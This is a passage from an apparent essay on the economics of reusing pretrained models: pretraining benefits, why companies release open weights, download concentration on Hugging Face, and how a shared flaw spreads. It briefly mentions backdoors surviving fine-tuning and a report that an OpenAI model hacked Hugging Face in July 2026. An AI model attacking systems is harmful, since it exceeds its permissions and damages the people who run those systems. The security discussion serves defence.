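Pretraining still helps with many image tasks. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), it raised one network's accuracy on cell images from 88.0% to 91.4%, and a much smaller pretrained network reached 90.0%, more than the larger one trained from scratch. But more pretraining is not always better. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), following ImageNet pretraining with a second round on similar wildlife photographs shortened fine-tuning but did not improve accuracy.

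The case for reuse is weaker for data other than text and everyday photographs. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta et al., 2024) compared large pretrained models for genomics, satellite images and time series with simple models trained only on the data for each task. On 18 genomics tasks, the simple models averaged 0.761 and the best pretrained model 0.725. In forecasting, a classical method that predicts the next value from a weighted sum of earlier ones matched or beat every open-source pretrained model tested. The team also made sure that building the simple models never took substantially more computing than fine-tuning a pretrained one. In the cost model, *s* was therefore hardly larger than *a*, so no realistic number of users would have saved enough computing to offset the pretraining.

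More recent results for body signals are mixed. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) compares pretrained models with identical designs trained from scratch on 19 datasets of electrical signals from muscles. Pretraining added about 16 percentage points for two versions of one model, Chronos-2, but several other designs did worse with it. For brain signals, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, found that pretraining improved accuracy and that the gain grew with the amount of labelled data. He and colleagues saw the opposite on COCO, so a team with plenty of its own data may still benefit from pretraining.

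Very small models can be the better choice when the task is narrow. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict the next step in a business process from a record of the previous steps. The smallest models trained from scratch scored higher than fine-tuned versions of two much larger language models, GPT-2 and Qwen-3. Such records probably have little in common with the text used to pretrain language models.

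### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers only training. A user also has to check whether the adapted model works, and general benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a test on the user's own data. In the open-source projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied, some developers added more pretrained models just to check the ones they already had, which left them with more models to maintain.

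A model that is free to download can still come with legal conditions. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the licence fields were empty. Where they could trace licences from parent to child models, 34.8% of the patterns were incompatible, most often because the parent's licence allowed only non-commercial use while the child's allowed commercial use. A company that builds on such a child model may have to pay a lawyer or start again from another model.

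Depending on a supplier also has drawbacks, though they are hard to measure. Developers cited changes to the original model among their reasons for altering the models in their projects. A stored copy of the weights protects a user if the download page is deleted, but if the model's developer abandons it, there may be nobody left who can correct its faults.

Inference, which means running the finished model, can cost more than adapting it. Suppose reuse saves $10,000 in training, but the reused model costs a tenth of a cent more per query than a small one built for the purpose. After ten million queries, the extra inference cost cancels the saving. When many users need variants of one large model, sharing it makes inference cheaper. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that runs thousands of LoRA adapters on a single copy of the base model. Fully fine-tuned versions would each need a complete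 copy, which is about 350 GB for a model the size of GPT-3.

Reuse also adds the cost of security checks, because a backdoor in the base model may survive fine-tuning. If each user spends *v* on checks, the shared total becomes *C* + *n*(*a* + *v*). If *v* is $50,000 and the other values are the same as in the illustration, a hundred users pay $6.1 million in total, still far below $100 million. But a user who could train an adequate small model for $20,000 would pay more for reuse, since the checks alone cost $50,000.

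## Why developers release models that were expensive to train

A free pretrained model saves its users the cost of training their own, but that saving doesn't explain why a company would pay to train the model.

Meta is the best-documented case. It released its Llama language models for download between 2023 and 2025. By November 2024, according to Fortune (2024), users had downloaded them over 600 million times, and companies as large as Goldman Sachs and AT&T were using them for free. Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion that year, and some investors struggled to see when revenue would justify it. Abhishek Nagaraj, a professor at Berkeley, called the benefit to Meta "the big puzzle".

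### Earning the money elsewhere

Two products are complements if people who use one also want the other, as with printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so a company may give away a model to sell more of its complements.

Chips are the clearest case, because every language model needs them no matter who trained it. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. Cloud services are a weaker case. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, rents out the computing needed to run a large model, but someone who downloads a large Qwen model can rent from Amazon instead, so Alibaba gets only part of the extra demand.

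Advertising does not fully explain why Meta releases model weights. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and a better model may keep people in its apps for longer, but Meta could use the model there without releasing the weights. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for spreading AI widely in an essay called *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay is about 6,500 words long and never mentions advertising, as PPC Land pointed out in a headline. This is only weak evidence against an advertising motive, since companies rarely dwell on their commercial interests in a manifesto. The essay does describe another source of income. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing to those willing to pay.

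A free model can also hurt a competitor that sells access to a similar one. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because its business did not rely on selling access to models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's business did rely on selling access. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company had been on the wrong side of history on this question. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. These events suggest that free models affect the sellers of paid ones, but they don't show that anyone released a model for that purpose.

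### What outsiders contribute

Zuckerberg also hoped that Llama would become a standard. He cited as a precedent the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server and data centre designs. Suppliers adopted the designs, and he said this saved Meta billions of dollars.

Llama attracted outside work. Within weeks of its first release in 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs the model on an ordinary laptop. In a memo leaked that May, a Google researcher concluded that Meta was getting an enormous amount of free labour.

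Much of this labour also benefited Meta's competitors, because llama.cpp soon ran other developers' models. Calling Llama a "standard" overstates how firmly it tied users to Meta. A developer can often replace a Llama model with a Qwen model by changing a name in one line of code, whereas a manufacturer that has retooled its factory for a server design has a reason to keep using that design.

Releasing a model can also help a developer recruit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that a company gains respect by giving its work away. But a public release also lets outsiders see when a model is weak. Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, and Meta had to deny that it had trained the model on test questions.

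### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, use game theory to study how a developer and its users might share costs and revenue. A generalist builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it to one field. They first agree that the generalist will receive a share *δ* of the revenue. The generalist then brings the model to performance *α*₀, and the specialist raises it to *α*₁. In the simplest version, revenue equals *α*₁, so the profits are

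generalist: *δα*₁ − cost of reaching *α*₀,

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*α*₁ − cost of raising *α*₀ to *α*₁.

In the paper's illustration, the generalist builds a model with performance 21, and the specialist improves it to 25. The generalist gets 80%, so it receives 20 and the specialist receives 5, before costs.

To see how the share affects investment, suppose each point of performance earns $1 million, and each further point costs more than the last. The generalist pays 0.01*α*₀² million dollars, so 10 points cost $1 million and 50 points cost $25 million. The specialist pays twice as much for the same improvement, 0.02(*α*₁ − *α*₀)². Each invests until another point would cost more than it brings in. With these costs, *Fine-Tuning Games* gives *α*₀ = 50*δ* and an improvement of 25(1 − *δ*):

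| Generalist's share | General model (*α*₀) | Final product (*α*₁) | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | $12.5 million |
| one third | 16.7 | 33.3 | $8.3 million | $16.7 million |
| two thirds | 33.3 | 41.7 | $16.7 million | $12.5 million |
| all | 50 | 50 | $25 million | 0 |

A specialist that could set the terms would still give up a third of the revenue, because it gains more from a better general model than from a larger share. If the generalist had the higher costs instead, it would also leave a third to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets other companies sell apps for the iPhone and shares the revenue with them.

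The first row represents free release. The generalist gets no share of the revenue, so it builds nothing and the specialist has to start from zero. A developer that gives its model away therefore needs income from outside the game.

Suppose, in the example, that Meta also earns $0.3 million elsewhere for every point of the general model's performance. It then builds a model with performance 15 and makes a profit of $2.25 million, while the specialist, who pays nothing for the model, makes $27.5 million. The specialist does better than in any row of the table, but the general model is worse than the one it would get by paying a third of its revenue. Free release leads to as much investment as a paid agreement only if the developer earns as much per point from outside income as it would from a share of the specialist's revenue.

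Outside improvements make release more attractive. If Meta's extra income depends on the performance of the final product, which the specialist raises to 40 points, Meta's profit rises from $2.25 million to $9.75 million. Meta still builds a model with performance 15, because each further point it adds itself brings in the same $0.3 million as before.

When the game has many specialists, Laufer and colleagues divide them into contributors, who improve the model before selling it, free-riders, who sell it unchanged, and abstainers, who don't use it. A specialist is a free-rider if it can profit from the unimproved model and a small improvement would cost more than it brings in. Free-riders in the game still pay the generalist its agreed share, whereas they pay nothing when a model is released for free.

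The game simplifies by assuming that everyone knows everyone else's costs and that the parties agree on shares before they invest. Meta, for example, never negotiated with most users of Llama. But the game predicts that a developer will become less willing to release its models once it starts to sell access to them, and this can be tested.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta's behaviour since 2025 mostly fits that prediction. After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, was closed, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy.

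| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to April 2025 | Llama, four generations | released |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | closed |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | released |
| 12 October 2026 | Wonder and Wonder Full | closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | released |

*Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that in July Meta offered developers access to version 1.1 of Muse Spark through an API, which lets programs send queries to a model on Meta's own computers. Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing". Meta was now selling what it had previously given away, so releasing the weights would have undercut its own product.

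A month later Meta began to release weights again. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a PC with one graphics card, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Muse Spark Open followed more than nine weeks later. It is far larger than Glimmer, although only 42 billion of its weights are active at a time.

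There are two main explanations for the closed period. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change of strategy to the reception of Llama 4. The Next Web (2026) interprets it as a decision to keep technical advances from competitors while Meta was trying to catch up. The later releases fit the second explanation better. If embarrassment over a weak model had been the only reason, Meta could have released the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark in April. It waited six months, by which time it had better models to sell. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) notes that Wonder and Wonder Full, which Meta claims rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, had come out days earlier.

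This looks like a policy of releasing small models and the second-best large one, though a single pair of October launches is limited evidence. Safety may also have influenced the decision. Misuse is a common argument against open release, and Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the company's release criteria. Zuckerberg has promised that independent directors will approve such criteria in future, which would let them stop a release for reasons unrelated to revenue.

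People who built on Llama can still use their copies, but The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes the Llama series as apparently heading towards retirement, which makes corrections to old versions less likely.

### Mistral's licence

On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral offered a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through its own API and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it put them on Hugging Face on 29 October, so users could check that it had kept its promise. The model has about a trillion weights, of which about 52 billion are active at a time.

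The licence helps explain why Mistral released this model, even though it sells access to models and the fine-tuning game therefore suggests it should have kept this one closed. Users may train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it as a service needs a separate paid licence. Mistral therefore gives the model to customers who want to run it themselves and charges the companies most likely to compete with its own service. Selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get access to a specialised version.

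Investors have funded this strategy. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. The money pays for training now, but the investors will eventually expect a return, and Mistral may then restrict its licences further.

### Chinese developers and national policy

Chinese companies released most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, and their motives differ. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. This outside income let DeepSeek publish models before it had much revenue from them. Alibaba's obvious motive is to sell cloud services.

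Distrust abroad gives Chinese developers another reason to release their models. A European bank may refuse to send customer data to a company in China but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. US export controls also limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, which makes it harder for them to serve foreign customers themselves. If the weights are open, foreign hosts can serve those customers instead. These reasons are plausible inferences from the companies' situation, and public statements alone could not confirm them.

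Open-weight models can also attract users who need help with tasks that closed models restrict. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push* reports that when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models had restrictions on cybersecurity work.

Alibaba has changed its policy too. It did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, but Business Standard counts Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models of August 2026. China's government encourages such releases. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for support for open-source communities, though this general call doesn't show that the policy caused any particular release.

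The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also favours open models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. According to two sources cited by The Straits Times, the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through voluntary safety tests. This may make releasing a model slightly cheaper than keeping it closed.

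Companies also cite national competition when they ask for favourable policies. Zuckerberg argues that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that US policy must change if American open models are to lead. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that in the same essay he defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and supports keeping the export controls on chips. These policies would help Meta whether or not it released another model, so the patriotic argument is poor evidence of why it releases models.

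### The free-rider objection

Users of a free model have an incentive to let others fund it, just as users of a free dataset have an incentive to let others maintain it. Suppose training costs $1 million and a hundred companies would each gain $50,000 from the model. Together they would gain $5 million, but no company would pay for the training alone. As a result, there may be too few free models, or they may disappear when their sponsors lose interest.

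Free-riders do no harm to a non-rival good as long as one developer gains enough to pay for it alone. A company that earned $1.2 million in extra cloud sales from the model would train it and could ignore the other users. But a hundred companies would then depend on one company's finances. If the extra sales fell to $900,000, the developer would stop, even though the model was still worth $5 million to everyone else. Meta's closed period is roughly what one would expect when the costs and benefits change for a single sponsor.

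Developers can also make the largest free-riders pay. Mistral does this with its hosting clause, and Llama's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Such terms protect revenue and have little effect on a clinic or a university, but they make the model less open. The European Union's AI Act relaxes some duties for models under free licences, but a developer that charges for hosting may not qualify. The relief also excludes models with systemic risk, which the law presumes for very large training runs.

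Many users of a released model contribute something back, such as compressed versions or fault reports. But these contributions rarely cover the cost of the next training run, and contributors can switch to another developer's model as easily as any other user can.

Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, objects to relying on company sponsors at all. He agrees with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but told Sentinel Colorado that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models. He wants support for open-source AI "beyond these corporate interests".

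### Models paid for by governments and charities

Some open models receive outside funding. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has released its OLMo language models since 2024 together with their training data, code and intermediate versions. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project in which the institute builds open models for science.

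Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights. The developers trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens of public text and published the programs for rebuilding the dataset. The body that governs the two universities has set aside 20 million Swiss francs for the institute behind the project from 2025 to 2028, and the supercomputing centre supplies the computing power.

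At six operations per weight for each training token, the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek's V3. At V3's price per operation, that computing would cost around $11 million, a little under half the value of the four-year grant.

These budgets are far smaller than the up to $145 billion that Meta plans to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because Meta's data centres also run its apps for billions of users. The Allen Institute's $152 million would cover 27 training runs at the published cost of V3, but not the staff and failed experiments behind them. Public money can therefore pay for useful open models, but probably not for the most capable ones.

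Universities and research institutes have less reason than Meta to withhold a good model, because they gain from citations and don't sell access to it. They also have less reason to hide the training data, which many companies keep secret for legal and competitive reasons. But most of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted in 2025 were of models whose training data was not available.

Public grants end, and a new government can cancel them. The money also isn't entirely independent of commercial interests, since half of the Allen Institute's project depends on Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run their own models.

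## How concentrated the reuse of datasets and models is

Developers can choose among millions of models on Hugging Face, and companies, charities and universities keep adding more. The third premise of the argument is that most users still use the same few. Whether that is true depends on whether one counts models, the people who make or repackage them, or the sites that distribute them.

### Two measures of concentration

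The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of squared market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of supplier *i*. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Ten suppliers with 10% each give 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, and a monopoly gives 1. (Authorities usually work in percentages, which turns 0.38 into 3,800.) The index also equals the probability that two users picked at random have the same supplier, so it directly measures how much users depend on the same source.

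The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the suppliers are. If supplier *i* has *x*ᵢ users and the average is *x̄*, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ÷ (2*n*²*x̄*).

The Gini coefficient, *G*, is 0 when all suppliers are the same size and approaches 1 when one of many has all the users. For shares of 50, 30 and 20, the differences between pairs are 20, 30 and 10. The sum counts each difference twice, so *G* = 120 ÷ (2 × 9 × 33.3) = 0.20.

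The two measures can disagree:

| Market | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ten suppliers with 10% each | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two suppliers with 50% each | 0.50 | 0 |
| Three suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| The same three and 97 that nobody uses | 0.38 | 0.98 |

A hub holds a great many models that hardly anyone downloads, so its Gini coefficient will be high however downloads are split among the popular ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is more informative for security.

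### Datasets in research papers

The best-known counts of dataset reuse are several years old. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used data from Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. Its analysis of where datasets come from covered 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets in 26,535 papers, and credited each dataset to the institution of its last author. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses, and the Gini coefficient for institutions had risen above 0.80.

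Reuse may depend less heavily on a few sources than the twelve institutions' combined share suggests. If each had an equal share of just over 4%, together they would add only 0.02 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, meaning that two uses picked at random would come from the same one of the twelve about 2% of the time. The index would be higher if one or two of them were much larger than the rest.

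Concentration was also growing within research tasks such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. The median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that Gini coefficients had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though by less in language processing.

Researchers often borrowed datasets that somebody had made for another task. ImageNet, for example, began as a test of object recognition and became a common test for programs that generate images. The table gives the median task in each field:

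| Field | Share of use that relied on borrowed datasets | Share of datasets made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology, such as transfer learning | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In most tasks, researchers made more datasets than they imported but used the imported ones more, so a shortage of alternatives doesn't explain the concentration. The value of a common test set is a better explanation. Cost and access probably matter too, since few institutions can obtain medical records or self-driving car logs.

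Eight datasets dominated face recognition. They included MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, even though their makers had withdrawn both by the time of the study. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M withdrew it because of serious ethical violations.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) drew on the same catalogue a year later in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They found that as many papers used the top 5% of vision datasets as used all the rest. For language datasets, it was the top 10%. Some of this concentration arises because older datasets have had more time to collect papers. Among datasets with first results in 2018, it took the top 21% in vision and the top 22% in language to match the rest. Popularity was therefore still uneven among datasets of the same age, but much less so than in the catalogue as a whole.

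Both studies ended before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they cover research papers, which may not resemble commercial use. The catalogue also has gaps because it was compiled by volunteers and automatic searches. The supply of datasets has since grown. Koch and colleagues counted 4,384 datasets in the catalogue in 2021, while Hugging Face had at least 500,000 by September 2026, according to figures from Nvidia in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. But a larger supply does not necessarily spread use more evenly, since researchers working on some tasks neglected the datasets created for those tasks.

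### Downloads of models

The record for models is more recent and much larger. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its download logs covering June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

Two further choices affect the results. For most comparisons, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because old models attract many automatic downloads. They also had to decide whom to credit when someone downloads a derivative. One rule credits the account that uploaded the file, and the other credits the developer of the base model. If a user downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model from a hobbyist's page, the first rule credits the hobbyist and the second credits Alibaba.

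Downloads are concentrated on a small fraction of models. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most downloaded models of each week for 265 weeks and found only 2,875 different models. These were 0.3% of the models in the study but received 49.6% of all downloads. No single model came close to dominating, however. Among models released in the last year of the data, the most downloaded, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of the group's downloads. The shares of the ten most popular models imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index below 0.01, which means that two downloads picked at random would be of the same model less than 1% of the time.

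Among developers, the pattern changed twice in five years. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, mostly of small models that classify text and images or convert them into numbers for searching. The top 100 developers had over 90%. The index began at around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries in 2021. (The paper gives these two values in the opposite order, but an index of 0.6 for developers is impossible if the three largest American ones had at most 60% between them.)

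The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 ended this period. LoRA let thousands of people cheaply make adapters that gave it a particular artistic style. Image generators of this type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. Companies' share fell from 69% up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

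In 2025 concentration began to rise again, now around Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Qwen together had about 14% of downloads of recent models, and China's share of 17.1% exceeded that of the United States for the first time. Developer concentration was still far below its early level. The shares of the ten largest accounts in 2025 imply an index of roughly 0.05, compared with 0.3 in 2021. The comparison isn't strict, because the two figures may be based on different rules for crediting derivatives, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

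### What a download count leaves out

Download counts are a poor measure of use. A hospital that downloads a model once and runs it on a million scans adds one to the count, while a test server that downloads the same model every night and does nothing useful with it adds 365 a year, even though the count is limited to one download per user per day. Longpre and colleagues report that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change.

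Excluding models more than a year old removes much of this automatic traffic but also some real use. The clinic's classifier starts from ResNet18, a design more than ten years old, and a user who downloaded weights of that age would not be counted in the filtered figures. Old models in working systems matter especially for security because people may have stopped checking them.

The choice of filter can change which model comes first. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded model in their snapshot was a sexual-image detector from Falconsai, a small developer. It isn't in the top ten in Longpre and colleagues' filtered figures, either for the whole period or for the last year. Websites probably run such a detector automatically on users' uploads, and this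 real use is hard to distinguish from a test server's.

The logs also omit closed models, models that people obtain elsewhere, and models that developers have since deleted. In one study that Longpre and colleagues cite, closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, so a 10% share of downloads is a much smaller share of all AI use. Longpre and colleagues recommend using the figures for broad trends and relative popularity, and advise against reading them as precise measures of concentration.

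### Model families

Counting derivatives avoids some of these problems, because making one takes deliberate work. Hugging Face lets developers name the model they started from, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these entries to build family trees of models.

The family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but one of those lines extends the tree to five generations. Quantized models rarely have descendants because people compress a model when they are ready to run it.

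The counts for the whole hub show how uneven the families are. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 pairs of a parent and a model fine-tuned from it, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. Each pair involves two models, so the average fine-tuned model has

2 × 119.8 million ÷ 191,072 ≈ 1,250 siblings.

A few huge families produce this average. A parent with 10,000 children accounts for about 50 million pairs of siblings, whereas 5,000 parents with two children each account for only 5,000 pairs in total. The image generator FLUX.1-dev, from the German company Black Forest Labs, has the most children.

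The same numbers give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index for parents of about 0.007, so two fine-tuned models picked at random share a parent about once in 150 times. They share an ancestor more often than that, because models with different parents can still descend from the same base model. About a fifth of the fine-tuned models had a parent that was itself fine-tuned, based on the 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child.

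These figures depend on what developers choose to declare, so a model whose developer left the field empty looks like the start of a new family. They also count an abandoned experiment the same as a model with a million users.

### Repackagers, libraries and the hub

Concentration among developers can fall while users still depend on a single repackager or hub. Suppose a hundred users choose evenly among ten developers. The index for developers is 0.10. If all the users download one person's compressed copies of the ten models from the same hub, the indexes for repackagers and hubs are both 1. Spreading the users evenly across ninety more developers would cut the developer index to 0.01 and leave the other two unchanged.

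Repackagers have become important because popular models are now too large for ordinary computers. A repackager downloads the original model, compresses it or converts it to the format a particular program needs, and uploads the result under its own name. Quantizing a model with 8 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 16 GB to 4 GB, which fits on a typical laptop. Quantized models rose from 1% of downloads in 2023 to 12% in 2025.

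In the year to August 2025, the account lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of recent models, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. It repackages models for LM Studio, a program for running language models on a personal computer. Two other repackagers were also in the top ten. They were comfy, which serves users of the image program ComfyUI, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple's computers. Longpre and colleagues report that the three together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and compare their role to that of cloud providers.

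A user of a repackaged model depends on both the base model's developer and the repackager. Some of the analyses by Longpre and colleagues credit repackaged files to the base developers, which leaves the repackagers out of the statistics. That is reasonable for a study of who makes models, but the omission matters for security because a repackager had the opportunity to alter the file.

Most users also rely on the same code to load their models. The most common library in the entries that Laufer and colleagues collected was transformers, which Hugging Face maintains and which provides `from_pretrained()`. Each entry records which library a model is meant for, not how many people use that library. But someone who switches from a Llama model to a Qwen model will often load both with the same library from the same hub.

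| What users may have in common | Evidence of concentration |
|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 had 2.8% of downloads of recent models |
| Account that uploaded the file | lmstudio-community had 16.4%, and three repackagers together had over 22% |
| Loading library | transformers is the most common library on Hugging Face |
| Hub | Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Nvidia |

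Concentration is probably highest at the hub, where the evidence is weakest. Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models, but their logs cover only that platform, so its share of the total can't be calculated from them. Nvidia's figures of 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies have the same limitation.

Hugging Face has alternatives. Alibaba runs a hub called ModelScope, some developers offer downloads from their own sites, and a company can keep its own copies of the models it needs. A user who learned that Hugging Face was unsafe could therefore switch fairly easily. But few users have a reason to switch while it works well, and switching doesn't help someone who has already unknowingly downloaded an altered file.

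### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. According to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automatic summary of Nvidia's stock-market filing, the price consists of $11.9 billion in cash for the shareholders and up to $1 billion in shares to retain employees. The purchase needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

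The main concern so far is competition. Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Department of Justice was asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials asked whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to the Reuters story carried by NDTV (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). They also want to know how Nvidia could use the platform to harm its rivals, according to Mint (*Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*).

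Developers who use chips from Nvidia's rivals, such as AMD and Google, also get their models from Hugging Face. An owner that favoured its own chips could, for example, list models prepared for those chips first or delay support for rivals' new chips. There is no evidence that Nvidia plans to do this.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, pledged that the Hugging Face hub would stay open to models, software, clouds and chips from across the industry and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia made a similar promise after its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which maintains open-source software that helps run supercomputers. AI specialists worried that they would lose access to that software. The Justice Department has examined that purchase too.

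A pledge of this kind depends on the company's leadership, and much of the reassurance in this one had rested on Huang. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* describes how observers wondered whether Nvidia would keep supporting open models after he resigned in November 2026. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replied that his company would keep fighting for open-source AI "harder than ever". Hugging Face gave no details about the state of the deal or its talks with Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive.

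The inquiry may not lead to any action. The Justice Department routinely asks other companies about proposed mergers, and its wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has so far led to no lawsuit over the deal.

Resolving the competition question would solve only part of the security problem, because just as many users would depend on one hub even if the department forced Nvidia to treat all chip makers equally or blocked the purchase. The purchase would change who controls the hub and who pays for its protection. Nvidia can afford to spend far more on security than Hugging Face could alone. But it would also control several parts of the supply chain, because it already sells the chips and publishes the Nemotron models, and it would acquire both the hub and the most common library for loading models from it.

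## How one shared flaw becomes a flaw in many systems

When many developers rely on the same dataset, model or hub, a problem there can reach all of them. It may be a mistake, an outage or an attack, and a safeguard against one of these can be useless against another. Storing a local copy is an example:

| Problem | What happens | Example | What a local copy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental common defect | A mistake in one component reaches everyone who uses it | Wrong labels in a public set of yeast images | Preserves the mistake |
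| Single point of failure | Many systems stop when one part stops | A hub goes offline, and applications that download their model at start-up cannot run | Keeps the application running |
| Single point of compromise | One deliberate change alters many systems | An attacker replaces the weights of a popular yeast detector | Protects only users who made their copy before the change |

Users notice an outage within minutes, but defective or compromised systems keep running and give wrong answers, perhaps for years. In a compromise, the attacker also tries to make the wrong answers hard to find.

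### A hundred firms and one component

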